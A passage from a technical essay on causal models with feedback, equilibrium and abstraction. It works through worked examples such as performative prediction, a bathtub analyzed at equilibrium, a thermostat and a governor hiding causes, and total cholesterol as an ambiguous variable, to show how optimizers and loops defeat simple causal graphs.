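Bongers and his coauthors repair the theory by requiring models to be simple, meaning that any subset of a model's equations has exactly one solution for the variables it determines, whatever values the other variables take. All acyclic models are simple, and so are some cyclic ones. A simple model stays simple after any intervention and after dropping any variables, and its arrows again show which variables an intervention can affect. The ministry's correction loop is not simple, because the equations for M and T alone have no unique solution.

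All six properties return for simple models, except that a weaker rule usually has to replace d-separation. In another example, x1 and x2 are independent noise, x3 = x1x4 + e3 and x4 = x2x3 + e4. Here x1 and x2 are dependent given x3 and x4, although d-separation implies that they are independent. Solving the two equations gives x3 = (x1e4 + e3)/(1 − x1x2), and x4 has the same denominator. The product of x1 and x2 therefore controls how much the loop amplifies its noise, which makes x1 and x2 dependent once x3 and x4 are known.

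The new rule is σ-separation. The analyst finds each group of variables that lie on loops together, replaces the group's equations with their joint solution, and applies d-separation to the resulting acyclic graph. In the example, x1 and x2 both become direct causes of x3 and x4. Because x3 and x4 are now colliders, holding them constant makes x1 and x2 dependent. Every σ-separation is also a d-separation, but not the reverse, so a graph with loops usually gives a designer fewer independences to check. For linear models, d-separation still works under mild conditions on the noise.

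With this replacement, Pearl's do-calculus and several algorithms for learning graphs from data carry over to simple models. Hidden common causes are harder to find. In an acyclic model, if seeing a variable at some value and setting it there lead to different predictions for a second variable, and the second does not affect the first, the two share a hidden common cause. Inside a loop, the predictions can differ without a hidden common cause, and Bongers and his coauthors know of no simple test that works there. Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a direct effect, a hidden common cause and feedback at equilibrium can all produce the same distribution of data, and that a larger sample does not distinguish them.

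These results do not address stability. In a linear model, unique solvability means only that certain matrices are invertible, which for the school's three variables means b ≠ 1. The school with b = 1.1 is therefore a simple model, so every theorem applies to it, and the resulting calculation gives a score of −10x. To know whether any school would ever reach that score, a designer needs a separate argument about how the system changes over time.

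### Predictors that change their own data

The school's loop exists because a ministry chose a funding rule. Loops also form when someone merely acts on a forecast. The leading example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, the model learns partly from the consequences of its own forecasts.

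One formal model of this feedback loop describes a predictor by its parameters θ and writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people act on its predictions. An optimal point is a θ with the lowest average error on the data it causes itself. A stable point is a θ with the lowest average error of all predictors on D(θ), so retraining on that data cannot improve it. Stability therefore compares all predictors on the data that θ produced, while optimality compares each predictor on the data it would produce if people acted on it.

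A biased coin shows that the stable point and the optimal point can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how far the forecast moves the outcome. The error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Retraining on the data from the last forecast gives a new θ of μ + ε × (old θ), which leads to the stable point μ/(1 − ε), where retraining no longer changes θ. The optimal point, which minimizes the error after accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome, is μ/(1 − 2ε).

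With μ and ε both 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Predictor | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | True probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor's forecast is the least accurate of the three. It exaggerates the coin's bias by 7 percentage points, but this pushes the coin further from even odds, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. If squared error is a proxy for forecast accuracy, a strong optimizer can lower it by making the world more predictable while its forecasts get worse.

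Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move when θ changes by one unit, measured by how far one has to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. The slope of the error function with respect to θ can change by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data, and its curvature in θ must be at least γ.

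A unit change in θ moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the error by at most εβ. Because the error curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this change moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most this ratio, which corresponds to b. At a ratio of 0.5, four rounds cut the distance to less than a tenth. At 0.9, the same reduction can take 22 rounds.

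Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions fails. In one example the error is linear, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. A stable point exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. In another example no stable point exists. Suppose a school assigns tutors to a class whenever the predicted failure rate is at least one half, and every pupil passes with tutors and fails without them. If the forecast is 1, the school assigns tutors and the observed failure rate is 0. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0, the school withdraws the tutors, and the failure rate is 1. The optimal forecast is one half, which is wrong but high enough for the school to assign tutors. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), sudden jumps like this are common, because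 decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when feedback is weak. But a later paper, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), gives an example in which the only stable point is the worst possible one for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range where retraining is guaranteed to converge. With one parameter θ between −1 and 1, β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.7, each round moves θ 30 percent closer to 0. The average error there is 0, compared with −0.2 at θ = −1 or 1, on a scale that allows negative values. The earlier theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the optimum is within 1.4 of the stable point, and every permitted value is within 1.

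Retraining on data from several past rounds can help the model converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the convergence guarantee to somewhat stronger feedback when the predictor learns from the last two rounds together. Under its bound, the advantage disappears at five rounds, and with more than five the guarantee covers fewer problems than the guarantee for retraining on the latest round alone.

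This framework only partly repairs the fixed graph. Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets θ in an underlying causal graph. They require the map from θ to data to stay the same over time, so that deploying a predictor twice produces the same data. But applicants who learned last year how to game a loan model will not forget it when the bank brings the old model back. Their credit-scoring simulation starts from real data but assumes that each applicant shifts the features they can change by ε times the model's weights, so it can't show whether real applicants would follow such a rule.

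### Optimizers that respond to each other

The loop between a predictor and its data contains only one optimizer, or only one that matters. When several optimizers respond to each other, there may be no single outcome for the equations to describe. Suppose an inspector visits a school if and only if its teachers drill for the test, and the head teacher orders drilling if and only if no inspector is coming. If A stands for drilling and V for a visit, each 0 or 1, the equations are A = 1 − V and V = A. Together they require A = 1 − A, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If each side instead reacts to what the other did last year, the school goes through a four-year cycle: drilling without a visit, drilling with one, a visit without drilling, then neither.

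Two rival schools can have more than one equilibrium. If each head drills exactly when the other does, A = B and B = A, so either both schools drill or neither does. Pearl's standard definition of a causal model excludes cases with no equilibrium and cases with several, because it requires exactly one solution for each value of the noise.

In 2009, the econometricians Halbert White and Karim Chalak proposed settable systems, an extension designed for optimization, equilibrium and learning. It drops the requirement of a unique solution. Each variable has two roles, as a value that someone sets and as a response to the settings of other variables. One can then state what the head does if an inspector comes, and what the inspector does if the teachers drill, without assuming that both statements hold at once.

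White and Chalak also divide the variables into blocks, each controlled by one decision-maker, and let a variable's response depend on the division. For example, the head with ten units of effort puts all ten into teaching if someone else keeps the leaks at zero, but puts all ten into leaking if the head controls both. Pearl's model has one equation for teaching, but here the right equation depends on who controls the leaks.

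This lets a modeler write down the inspector's game without contradiction, but it does not predict which of the two equilibria the rival schools will reach. That depends on something the response functions leave out, such as what the schools did last year. If the heads choose at random, the inspector's game does have an equilibrium. When both sides care equally about every mismatch, the teachers drill half the time and the inspector visits half the time. To represent this equilibrium, the modeler has to replace the variables, so that A and V stand for probabilities instead of actions.

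## Does a graph of a system at equilibrium predict what an intervention will do?

The school's funding loop settles when b lies between −1 and 1, and many other loops settle. Analysts often see such a system only after it has settled, and they can draw an acyclic graph of the settled values alone. This graph can fit every record and still wrongly predict what happens when someone holds one of its variables fixed.

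### The bathtub

In 1994, Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon analyzed a bathtub with water running in from a faucet and out through a drain. Let I be the inflow, O the outflow, K the size of the drain, D the depth of the water and P the pressure at the drain. In suitable units, the tub has three mechanisms:

- Outflow: O = KP
- Pressure: P = D
- Depth: D rises at a rate of I − O

Suppose I is 10 and K is 2. At a depth of 3 the outflow is 6, so the water rises, and at a depth of 7 the outflow is 14, so it falls. It settles at a depth of 5, where the outflow is 10. If someone then widens the drain to K = 4, the outflow jumps to 20 and the water falls until the depth is 2.5 and the outflow is 10 again.

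An analyst can graph the settled tub using causal ordering, a method Simon published in 1953. It puts the variables in the order in which one can solve for them. The depth is not changing, so O = I, and the faucet alone determines the outflow. Next, O = KP gives P = O/K, and P = D gives the depth. The resulting graph is I → O → P → D, with another arrow from K to P.

These arrows look backward, because deep water causes high pressure and not the reverse, but the graph still makes many correct predictions. Widening the drain halves the settled pressure and depth without changing the settled outflow, while doubling the inflow doubles all three. The graph also implies the right independences. For example, across many tubs with unrelated faucets and drains, drain size is independent of settled outflow.

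Suppose someone keeps the wide-drain tub at a depth of 5 by adding a hose that supplies the extra water needed. Water at a depth of 5 exerts a pressure of 5, so the outflow is 20, and the hose supplies the 10 units that the faucet does not. The graph, however, still predicts a pressure of 2.5 and an outflow of 10, because do(D = 5) cuts the arrow from P to D and changes nothing else.

| Tub with I = 10 | Depth | Pressure | Outflow |
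|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, settled | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| K = 4, settled | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| K = 4, depth held at 5, graph's prediction | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| K = 4, depth held at 5, actual result | 5 | 5 | 20 |

If someone instead replaces the drain with a pump that removes exactly 8 units a minute, the graph predicts that the tub will settle at a depth of 2. In reality, 2 more units flow in than out every minute, and the tub overflows.

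### The order of two operations

In the terms of *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003), the graph fails because equilibration and intervention do not commute, meaning that their order matters. Equilibration replaces a model of a changing system with a model of its settled values. For the tub, equilibrating first and then holding the depth at 5 gives an outflow of 10, while holding the depth at 5 first and then letting everything else settle gives 20.

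Dash observes that people commonly equilibrate first, building a model from equilibrium relationships and then using it to predict interventions. But an intervention generally knocks the system out of equilibrium, so intervening first and then equilibrating matches what happens. He proves that the two orders give different predictions for some models, and that in one class of these, holding certain variables fixed makes the system unstable, as with the outflow of the tub with the pump. All the models in this class contain feedback, though Dash does not prove that feedback is necessary or sufficient for the disagreement. He argues that such models are quite common.

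The graph also depends on how long the analyst waits between measurements. Dash simulated the bathtub and found that it has four correct structures, each for a different time scale. He could recover each one from the data by varying the time step. Two analysts who sample the same tub, one every second and the other every hour, may therefore draw different arrows and both be correct for their own data.

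### Is the graph wrong, or only misused?

Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, reply that Dash's graph encodes independences, which is why it fits the records, but is not a causal graph because its arrows do not reliably show the effects of interventions. On their account, equilibration and intervention do commute as long as each equation keeps a label for the mechanism it came from.

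In the tub, the labels change which equation an intervention removes. The equation O = I came from the mechanism for depth, so holding the depth fixed should remove it. Replacing it with D = 5 gives P = 5 and O = 4 × 5 = 20, which is correct. The graph instead treats O = I as the equation for outflow and P = D as the equation for depth, so do(D = 5) wrongly removes P = D. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) had already used this approach to derive a causal model without a time variable from differential equations.

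The graph's prediction is correct for a different experiment, described by Blom and her coauthors, in which someone controls the depth by changing the effective strength of gravity, for instance by accelerating the tub. At half the normal gravity, water at a depth of 5 exerts a pressure of only 2.5, so the tub with the wide drain settles at a depth of 5 with an outflow of 10. "Hold the depth at 5" can therefore mean at least two different interventions, and the graph does not specify which one its prediction covers.

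Another option is to keep the loop and write the depth equation as D = D + I − O, which holds only when inflow equals outflow. This cyclic model correctly predicts the effect of the hose. But its graph has a path from K to O, although the size of the drain has no effect on the settled outflow. The graph also implies only one of the tub's independences, the one between faucet and drain. Blom and colleagues therefore propose a graph with separate nodes for variables and equations. This works for many interventions, but to find the effect of the hose, an analyst still has to change the equations and then draw a new graph.

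In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger (2021) defends the equilibrium graph as causal. He rejects what Dash and Marek Druzdzel call the manipulation postulate, the rule that intervening on a variable breaks at most the arrows into it. His example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. The gas obeys PV = T in suitable units, where P is now pressure, V is volume and T is temperature. A weight on the piston keeps the pressure at 2, so at a temperature of 6 the volume is 3. Heating the gas to 12 doubles the volume to 6. Temperature and pressure are the causes here, and volume is the effect.

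If someone first pins the piston at a volume of 3, heating the gas to 12 raises the pressure to 4. Pressure is now the effect, and the graph has two arrows that the old one lacked, which violates the postulate. But Weinberger points out that the graph of the pinned piston also fails to predict what happens when someone removes the pin. The do-operator represents holding a variable fixed, but an ordinary equilibrium model has no symbol for releasing one. He argues that calling only the pinned graph adequate is arbitrary, since each graph is correct for one of the two actions.

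The weak point in Weinberger's defense is his claim that the weight intervenes on pressure. In the dynamic model, the weight first moves the piston, and the change in volume then changes the pressure. He admits he has no example of a physical action that indisputably counts as an intervention on pressure, and he justifies the arrow less directly, from how temperature changes the relationship between pressure and volume. He also objects that Blom and her coauthors deny that either equilibrium or dynamic graphs can be read causally, a position he considers incompatible with the rest of the literature.

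The dispute matters less than it may seem to someone who has to predict the outflow, because the three mechanisms give 20 on either view. Weinberger accepts that equilibrium graphs have the practical limitation of not marking which variables must not be held fixed. The graph implies that only the faucet can raise the outflow, so a designer who controls the faucet will feel safe even if someone pays for outflow. But an optimizer with a hose can still raise the outflow as far as the hose allows.

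Economists have a similar problem. *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics* (Dogra, 2024) argues that equilibrium models do not describe a process by which one of their internal variables affects another, so splitting the effect of a shock into "direct" and "indirect" parts can suggest misleading predictions. In the tub, a wider drain lets water out faster, which lowers the depth and then the pressure. The settled graph wrongly implies that the wider drain lowers the depth by lowering the pressure.

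### Equations that hold only under some interventions

Labels on the equations are enough for the tub, but not for every system. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, give the example of an enzyme that binds to a molecule, the substrate, and turns it into a product. Substrate flows in at a constant rate. Each enzyme molecule is either free or bound, so the free and bound amounts always add up to the initial total. With the rates they use in their simulations, the system settles as follows.

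| Total enzyme | Bound enzyme | Free enzyme | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 0.31 |

The equilibrium equations require only that bound enzyme is 0.36 and that free enzyme times substrate is 0.51. Both rows satisfy them, as would any other enzyme total above 0.36, so the equations do not determine which row will occur.

Adding the total to the equation for free enzyme does not solve the problem. Suppose an experimenter holds the substrate, the bound enzyme and the product fixed. Keeping the bound enzyme fixed means adding or removing some of it, so the original total no longer matters, and the free enzyme settles at a value that depends only on the variables held fixed. One structural equation can't give both this value and the value without intervention, which does depend on the original total. Blom and her coauthors prove that no SCM with these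 four concentrations as its variables represents the settled behavior completely.

Their alternative, the causal constraints model, lists for each equation the interventions under which it applies. For example, free and bound enzyme add up to the starting total unless someone holds one of them fixed. To predict an intervention, the analyst solves only the equations that still apply. If someone holds the free enzyme at 1, the equation for the total no longer applies, and the substrate settles at 0.51 whatever the starting amounts. If someone holds the bound enzyme at 0.5, the equations have no solution, which is correct because the real system never settles.

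The model is more accurate than an SCM, but in 2018 it had no graph, which Blom and colleagues list as a disadvantage. The modeler also has to know when each equation stops holding. This is manageable for a reaction with known chemistry, but much harder for a school, where someone may find a new way to produce marks.

### The gas law and causal zeros

Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, also begins with relationships that have no inherent direction, which he calls causal zeros. PV = T is an example, because the equation makes neither pressure nor volume the cause of the other. Kalinin stores the law in the model without arrows and adds them when someone intervenes.

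The intervention has to specify which variable someone sets and which variable responds. Suppose the gas is at P = 2, V = 3 and T = 6, and someone raises the pressure to 4. If the cylinder sits in a bath that keeps the temperature at 6, the volume falls to 1.5. If the piston is pinned and someone heats the gas until the pressure reaches 4, the volume stays at 3 and the temperature rises to 12. The instruction do(P = 4) fits both cases, so it does not determine the result. Once the intervention specifies the responding variable, the gas law becomes an ordinary structural equation for that variable, and the usual rules apply as long as the new arrows do not create a loop.

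Kalinin describes his advance over causal constraints models as narrow. Those models specify which equations still hold, while his method also turns an equation into a formula for a particular variable. Pearl objected that equilibrium relationships need no new kind of object because a modeler can describe the deeper mechanisms that produce them. Kalinin replies that in these cases the deeper mechanisms are the differential equations, and that a causal zero summarizes where their solutions settle.

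The proposal is a single-author preprint that Kalinin formalized with the AI model Fable 5. The theorem connecting causal zeros to differential equations has only a proof sketch, and it assumes that the system settles at a single point once the chosen variable is held fixed. The tub with the pump violates this assumption, as does the enzyme when its bound form is held at 0.5. The method therefore helps most when the modeler already knows that the system will settle at a single point under the intervention.

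Kalinin also suggests intervening on each variable in turn to find out whether a relationship has a fixed direction. Changing either the pressure or the volume can change the other. In the original school, teaching pupils raises their scores, but altering their scores leaves their skill unchanged.

### Effects that fade

When someone widens the drain from 2 to 4, the outflow goes from 10 to 20 and then returns to 10, but the change in depth lasts. In this model the outflow after t minutes is 10 + 10e^(−4t), so it is 11.4 after half a minute and 10.2 after a minute. An analyst who measures the outflow an hour later will find no effect from widening the drain.

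Kalinin cites recent work that separates these two cases by making the time of measurement part of the causal question. The distinction matters when someone optimizes a measurement. Suppose an inspector reads the outflow once a day and pays for high readings. The equilibrium graph implies that the drain doesn't affect the reading. But if the tub's owner keeps the drain at 2 all day and widens it to 4 as the inspector arrives, the reading is 20. Total outflow over the day can't exceed total inflow by more than the water stored in the tub, so a meter that records the total would remove most of the gain.

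Weinberger distinguishes a shock, which pushes a variable away from its settled value and then releases it, from a clamp, which holds it in place. Pouring a bucket of water into the tub is a shock, and the depth soon returns to where it was. If the hose is left running, which is a clamp, the depth settles at a different level. The do-operator represents clamps, so a pilot study that uses shocks can miss a large effect of clamping if the outcome is measured after the system has settled again.

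Hidden common causes can also make equilibrium data misleading. Suppose half the homes in a town have an inflow of 10 and a drain of 2, and the other half have an inflow of 20 and a drain of 4, because the builder installed bigger versions of both. Every tub settles at a depth of 5. An analyst without faucet records will find that homes with wide drains have twice the outflow and the same depth, and may conclude that doubling a drain's size doubles the outflow without changing the depth. It would actually leave the outflow unchanged in the long run and halve the depth. Kalinin notes that an unrecorded variable in an equilibrium relationship is not automatically a confounder. If faucets and drains were unrelated, the missing records would only add variation to the outflow.

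### How good control hides causes

Feedback can also make a cause uncorrelated with its effect. Suppose the indoor temperature of a house is S + H, where S is the outdoor temperature and H is the number of degrees the heater adds. The heater exactly offsets the weather, so H = 20 − S. The indoor temperature stays at 20 except for small disturbances, such as an open door, that the heater does not react to. The indoor temperature is therefore uncorrelated with both the outdoor temperature and the heating, although each of them affects it degree for degree.

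This is a failure of faithfulness, as in the school where extra teaching cut into test drill and its two effects on the score canceled. When effects cancel by coincidence, a small change in either one reveals them. Here the cancellation persists because the heater adjusts whenever the weather changes. Regressing on both causes does not help, because S + H is 20 every day, so a model in which both have an effect of 1 fits the data exactly as well as a model in which neither has any effect.

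Imperfect control leaves some evidence of how heating affects indoor temperature, though less as control improves. If the heater misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between heating and indoor temperature is about 0.10. An analyst would need nearly 400 independent days of data to have an even chance of detecting that correlation at the 5 percent significance level. An analyst who also records the outdoor temperature can estimate its effect and the effect of heating much sooner, because the heater's random errors vary the heating independently of the weather.

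The Watt governor, which regulates steam engines, is a more realistic example because it does not cancel disturbances exactly. The engine turns a spindle carrying two balls on arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the engine's varying demand for energy. He considers the usual textbook description, that the governor keeps the engine's speed constant, inaccurate because the speed depends weakly on the load.

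A toy version with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the engine's speed rises at a rate equal to steam minus load, and the governor sets steam to 110 minus the speed. With a load of 10, the engine settles at a speed of 100 with 10 units of steam. With a load of 12, it settles at 98 with 12 units, so steam has risen by 20 percent while speed has fallen by 2 percent.

If a worker disconnects the governor and opens the valve at a constant load, the engine speeds up. But in this engine's records, more steam goes with lower speed, so an analyst who doesn't know the load may conclude that steam slows the engine. Control can therefore reverse the apparent sign of an effect as well as hide it.

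The governor also works only if nothing else holds the speed fixed. If a second machine holds the speed at 100, the governor supplies 10 units of steam at every load and no longer matches supply to demand. Weinberger concludes more generally that such control works only if people don't intervene directly on the variable it regulates. He applies this to body temperature and blood pressure, which he says fluctuate to meet changing energy needs instead of staying constant.

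### Learning a graph from data that an optimizer has shaped

An optimizer with a target can act like the heater. Suppose the ministry requires a mean score of 10 and pays nothing for higher scores. The head leaks just enough of the answers to make up any shortfall, so L = (10 − G)/4, where G is now the mean skill in a given year.

| Year | Mean skill | Leaked answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
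| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

In the earlier example, the leak was undetectable in the records because L had never varied. Here L varies from year to year, but an analyst with a complete record of it would still find no correlation with the score. Skill is also uncorrelated with the score, so an algorithm that learns arrows from independences would leave the score unconnected to both of its causes.

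Such algorithms can also draw arrows that do not correspond to effects. Blom and her coauthors explain that when Dash gave a standard learning algorithm equilibrium data from simulated tubs, it returned the graph that runs from outflow to pressure to depth. The algorithm worked as intended, since that graph encodes the independences in the data, but it would be a mistake to use the graph to predict the hose's effects.

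The designer can look for a measurement that the optimizer isn't controlling. If the pupils take the second test, whose answers never leak, its mean score follows their skill from 10 to 8 to 6. The designer can also measure the system more often, to catch changes before the optimizer responds, though this requires knowing how fast it responds.

An experiment is more reliable if the analyst uses only the variation it adds. Suppose a head gives each class exactly enough teaching to offset its lack of talent, so T = −U_G and every class's skill is 0. Teaching then appears to do nothing. If the head agrees to add a random amount Z, with variance 0.25, to each class's teaching, skill equals Z. Regressing skill on total teaching gives an effect of only 0.2, because most of the variation in teaching still offsets talent. Regressing skill on Z alone gives the correct effect of 1.

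A randomized experiment works only if the optimizer does not interfere with it. Suppose inspectors send extra teachers to randomly chosen classes without the head's agreement, and the head moves the school's own teachers out of those classes to keep every class at its target. Skill does not change, so the inspectors find that extra teachers have no effect. Their estimate is correct for a school whose head has that target, but wrong for the same school under a head who leaves the teachers where they are.

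## What if the graph's variables stop describing the world?

A randomized experiment can mislead even when nobody interferes with it, because the variable the experimenter sets may be the sum of two variables with different effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Blood carries cholesterol in two forms, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL), and the current medical consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. The graph total cholesterol → heart disease therefore has a faulty node, and adding another arrow between its two variables cannot fix it.

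### One total, two risks

Suppose, in illustrative units, that a patient's risk is 2 × LDL − HDL. A patient with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 200 and a risk of 250. A patient with 100 of each has the same total but a risk of 100. Different ways of carrying out do(total = 200) can therefore lead to very different risks.

Suppose a clinic pays its doctors to lower total cholesterol. Every patient in its records has three times as much LDL as HDL, so the formula risk = 1.25 × total fits the records exactly. The doctors can lower total cholesterol in several ways for a patient with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50.

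| How the total falls from 200 to 170 | LDL | HDL | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds fall by 15 percent | 127.5 | 42.5 | 212.5 |
| Only LDL falls | 120 | 50 | 190 |
| Only HDL falls | 150 | 20 | 280 |

The formula predicts a risk of 212.5 in every row. An optimizer that targets only total cholesterol has no reason to prefer one row to another, so it will choose the easiest. If that means cutting HDL, the total falls by 15 percent and the risk rises by 12 percent. Unlike the leaked answers, HDL was already in the graph, as part of the total.

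Medical researchers faced the same ambiguity. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes how some diet trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. In the toy model, a diet that adds 10 units of LDL raises total cholesterol by 10 and the risk by 20, while a diet that adds 10 units of HDL raises total cholesterol by 10 and lowers the risk by 10. Trials of these two diets would disagree about the effect of total cholesterol even if both were perfectly randomized.

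The philosopher Peter Spirtes analyzed such ambiguous manipulations with Richard Scheines in 2004. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes points out that nothing in a randomized experiment indicates that its variable is ambiguous. A researcher who tests only one diet gets a clear result, and only a second diet with a different mix can reveal the problem.

He gives a more abstract example with two coins on a table. Let C be 0 if the coins show the same face and 1 if they show different faces. Someone who wants to change C from 0 to 1 can turn over either coin. The choice makes no difference to C, but it matters if a prize depends on the left coin.

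The wrong variables can also suggest causes that don't exist. Spirtes takes two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent and have variance 1. He then describes them by the sums 2P1 + P2 and P1 + 2P2. These sums have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. An analyst who knew only the sums would probably look for a hidden common cause.

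The positions seem like the right variables here, because each particle occupies its own region of space and someone can move one without moving the other. Spirtes warns that this test doesn't help with variables such as a country's output and its inflation. It also doesn't show which variables people's actions will change. He suggests that one drug might lower LDL alone, while another might lower total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL the same.

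### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model, such as total → risk, agrees with a finer one, such as LDL → risk ← HDL. The definition that Rubenstein and colleagues propose has four parts:

- Each model comes with a list of the interventions it covers, which need not include every possible one.
- A function τ converts each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. Here it adds LDL and HDL and keeps the risk as it is.
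- A function ω converts each intervention on the fine list into one on the coarse list, and leaves no coarse intervention without a fine counterpart.
- For every intervention on the fine list, intervening in the fine model and then applying τ gives the same distribution as applying ω and then intervening in the coarse model.

They also require ω to preserve order, so that if one fine intervention consists of another plus a further change, the same is true of their coarse counterparts. Like Dash's test of equilibrium models, the definition depends on whether two operations give the same result in either order. Rubenstein and colleagues treat a model of settled values as one kind of coarse model.

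Suppose the fine list contains only interventions that keep LDL at three times HDL. Then ω converts do(LDL = 150, HDL = 50) into do(total = 200), and both models give a risk of 250. Similarly, ω converts do(LDL = 120, HDL = 40) into do(total = 160), and both give 200. The coarse model matches the fine model exactly for every intervention on this list.

If the list also includes do(LDL = 150, HDL = 20), the fine model gives a risk of 280 and the coarse one gives 212.5. Improving the coarse model's formula cannot fix this in general, because once the list includes both patients with a total of 200, the formula would have to give both 250 and 100 for the same input.

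Some actions have no counterpart in the coarse model. If a drug sets HDL to 20 in patients whose LDL varies, their total cholesterol still varies, whereas do(total = 170) gives everyone the same total. The drug does not correspond to setting the total to any value, so the coarse model makes no prediction about it.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) tighten the definition so that τ alone determines ω. They call a coarse model a strong abstraction only if it remains correct when the lists are as long as τ allows. The cholesterol model fails this test, as does a coarse model in one of their own examples. For their example, they note that a "sensible and useful" abstraction remains if the modeler does not allow the troublesome interventions on the fine model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also describes the lists as a way to keep only the interventions "that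 can actually be abstracted".

This is reasonable for a doctor who has one drug and knows what it does. But leaving an intervention off the list does not stop anyone from carrying it out. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a restricted list with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. Their list includes only removing one or both bulbs, because they assume that nobody can reach the switch and that the room has no curtains. Someone who brings curtains can darken the room in a way the list omits, although the physics of the room has not changed.

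An optimizer therefore undermines an abstraction by leading people to do things they didn't do before. In the clinic, the coarse formula was exact only because every past patient had the same ratio of LDL to HDL. Paying doctors to lower total cholesterol gives them a reason to look for treatments that change that ratio, if those are cheaper.

### Which actions count as interventions?

The theory of abstraction assumes that someone can tell which real actions correspond to which interventions in the fine-grained model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) prove in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that the obvious rule for deciding this is circular. Under that rule, an action counts as setting a variable if it gives the variable the intended values, leaves every other variable's dependence on its direct causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies.

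In the school example, the reversed model, where the score causes skill, wrongly predicts that writing a 3 into the register for every pupil raises their skill. A defender of the model can reply that the teacher must have intervened on skill as well as the score, because the model's equation for skill no longer holds after the teacher's action, and the obvious rule supports this reply.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that one can always defend a causal model against a failed prediction by saying that the action wasn't the intervention the model described. Under the obvious rule, an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction for that intervention, so no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the observational data.

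Other rules run into the same trouble if they meet four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- An action whose result matches the prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which others the modeler has listed.
- An action that creates dependences the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

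To prove this, suppose an action counts as an intervention d. Its result respects the graph, so some intervention b, perhaps one that changes every equation at once, reproduces that result exactly. If the modeler adds b to the list, the action counts as b, because the results match. It also still counts as d, because adding b can't change that. The two interventions must then make the same prediction, and b's is correct, so d's is too. A model can therefore never be wrong about an action that counts as one of its interventions.

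To make the model refutable, a modeler has to give up one of the requirements. One option is to assume that every action changes only one variable, and to accept that the model fails when this assumption is false. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this stricter rule to cholesterol. In their example, LDL and HDL vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average level of heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL. In passive data, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with half a unit more heart disease on average. But an action that raises everyone's LDL by 1 raises total cholesterol by 1 and heart disease by 2.

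Reversing the arrow doesn't help. If disease caused total cholesterol, an action that raised disease by 1 would raise the total by 1/6. But raising LDL by half a unit raises disease by 1 and the total by 1/2. The two variables are correlated, so a graph of them needs an arrow, and both directions give wrong predictions. Under the stricter rule, no causal graph of total cholesterol and heart disease is correct.

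The stricter rule makes it harder for any model to pass when the set of possible actions is larger, as it is for a stronger optimizer. Suppose each unit of A adds half a unit to B. One experiment raises A by 1, and B rises by 0.5. Another raises B by 1 and makes it independent of A, and A does not change. If an analyst knows that each experiment directly changed only one variable, the two together identify the graph. Then someone finds an action that raises both A and B by 1. Under the rule, this counts as the experiment on A, for which the model predicts a rise of 0.5 in B, so the model fails. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a modeler needs assumptions about the entire set of possible actions, as well as about the experiments.

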